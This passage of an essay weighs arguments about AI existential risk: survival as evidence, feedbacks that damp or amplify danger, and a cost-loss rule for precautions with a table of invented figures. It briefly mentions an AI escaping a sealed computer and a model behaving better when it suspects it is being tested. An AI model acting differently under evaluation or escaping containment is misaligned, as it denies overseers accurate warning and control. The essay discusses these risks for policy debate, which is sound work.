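Survival may still be evidence that the danger was low. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every marksman has missed. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Suppose two theories start out equally likely, and one gave civilization a 40 percent chance of surviving the past 80 years while the other made survival certain. Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the dangerous theory to 0.4/1.4, or 29 percent. Anyone who thinks survivors should ignore their own survival will leave it at 50 percent, and neither figure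 comes close to ruling the danger out.

The observer problem applies only to forecasts of total extinction. The famines Ehrlich predicted would have left billions of witnesses, and survivors can check whether smaller disasters have been getting worse. Palladium puts the death toll of the Second World War at around 7 percent of Europe's population, about the same share as in the Thirty Years' War, which armies fought with pikes and muskets. This comparison is a better argument for the skeptics than a list of failed prophecies, because survivors could have observed a rising share of deaths if there had been one.

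Even so, a trend in deaths from AI would be little help in estimating the risk people worry about. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that such a trend would describe today's systems, while people worry about much more capable ones.

### Would the missing feedbacks help or harm?

Many failed alarms left out a feedback that would reduce the danger, so skeptics expect the alarms about AI to have the same flaw. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, an essay from the side worried about AI, describes its author's own mistakes of this kind. The author expected lockdowns to make a larger difference during the pandemic, but people also stayed home on their own when hospitals filled up. The author also didn't foresee that a product like ChatGPT would alarm the public early and make it easier to propose regulation. One commenter calls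 the habit of forgetting that people react to danger "sleepwalk bias".

According to the essay, early writers on AI risk discussed at length whether a dangerous AI could escape from a sealed computer, but companies made matters worse by connecting their models to the internet because that made them more useful to customers.

henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, adds an amplifying feedback that runs through the warnings themselves. People who worried about AI helped to invent the training method that made language models into useful assistants, and to show how predictably larger models improve, which made them a safer investment. henryaj admits that all this might have happened anyway. If it would not have, the warnings sped up the danger, whereas the warnings about Y2K led people to reduce it.

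Whether damping feedbacks prevent a disaster depends on how fast people respond. If infections double every three days, they grow about 25-fold in two weeks, and many people change their behavior in about that time. A new law can easily take two years. If AI's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about 100-fold before the law took effect, though a model's danger does not grow in proportion to its time horizon. People also need to see a danger before they respond, and they get less warning if a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. The skeptics are right to expect a response, but past cases don't show that it would come in time.

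### When precaution pays

People often argue about the probability of a catastrophe as if it settled what to do. It also matters what a precaution costs and how much it would help. Let C be its cost, L the loss it would avoid if the catastrophe were otherwise to happen, and p the probability of the catastrophe. The precaution pays on average if p × L is greater than C, or

p > C / L

A business that can spend €20 to prevent a €100 loss from rain should do so whenever the chance of rain is above 20 percent.

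The table applies the rule to a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. The figures for the precautions are invented.

| Precaution | Cost | Share of the loss it avoids | Pays if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models and reporting accidents | $10 billion | 10% | 0.1% |
| A long pause in AI development | $5 trillion | 50% | 10% |
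| The same pause, if AI would have brought few benefits | $200 billion | 50% | 0.4% |
| The same pause, if most of the work moves elsewhere | $5 trillion | 5% | 100% |

In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent. By these figures, both should support testing and neither should support the expensive pause. Their disagreement matters only for the cheap pause, and only barely. But two people who read the history the same way and agree on 3 percent will disagree about a pause if one expects it to cost $5 trillion and the other $200 billion.

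Narayanan and Kapoor object that such reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. If the loss from extinction, L, includes everyone who might otherwise have lived, it has no obvious limit. If L were a billion times larger than in the table, the expensive pause would be justified at a probability of one in ten billion, and so would defenses against many far-fetched dangers.

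This is a good objection to any argument that needs an almost unlimited stake, but it doesn't affect the table, which counts only one year's output. Narayanan and Kapoor say that with billions of lives at risk, even a 1 percent chance would have drastic implications, so they mostly criticize the probabilities.

A government also has to apply the rule to every equally well-supported alarm. If each precaution costs $1 trillion and would prevent a $100 trillion loss, the policy pays only if more than one alarm in a hundred is true. The record of past alarms can help estimate that fraction, provided it includes both true and false alarms and covers ones with similar evidence.

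Narayanan and Kapoor also point to drawbacks of restricting AI models that are hard to express in dollars. Restrictions burden companies and users who have done no harm, and governments would have to keep tightening them because rivals can match the leading models within months. The American government once tried to restrict encryption, which now makes online banking possible. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather help hospitals and power companies find flaws in their software and improve the screening of synthetic biology orders, which would be useful even if AI never became a serious danger. The encryption example is hand-picked too, and *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* describes many hazards that governments restricted too late. But the case for precautions that are useful either way does not depend on these examples.

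One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay asked how they could be confident that restricting AI would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. The essay doesn't resolve this, but it places the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. No record of past forecasts can confirm or refute that principle about government, so people can agree on the history, the probability and the consequences and still disagree about whether a government may act.

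The cost-loss rule also treats the choice as now or never. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build the capacity to oversee powerful AI before they know what it will be able to do, so that they can choose policies later with better information. This costs much less than a pause, but it helps only if clear evidence of danger arrives in time to act on it.
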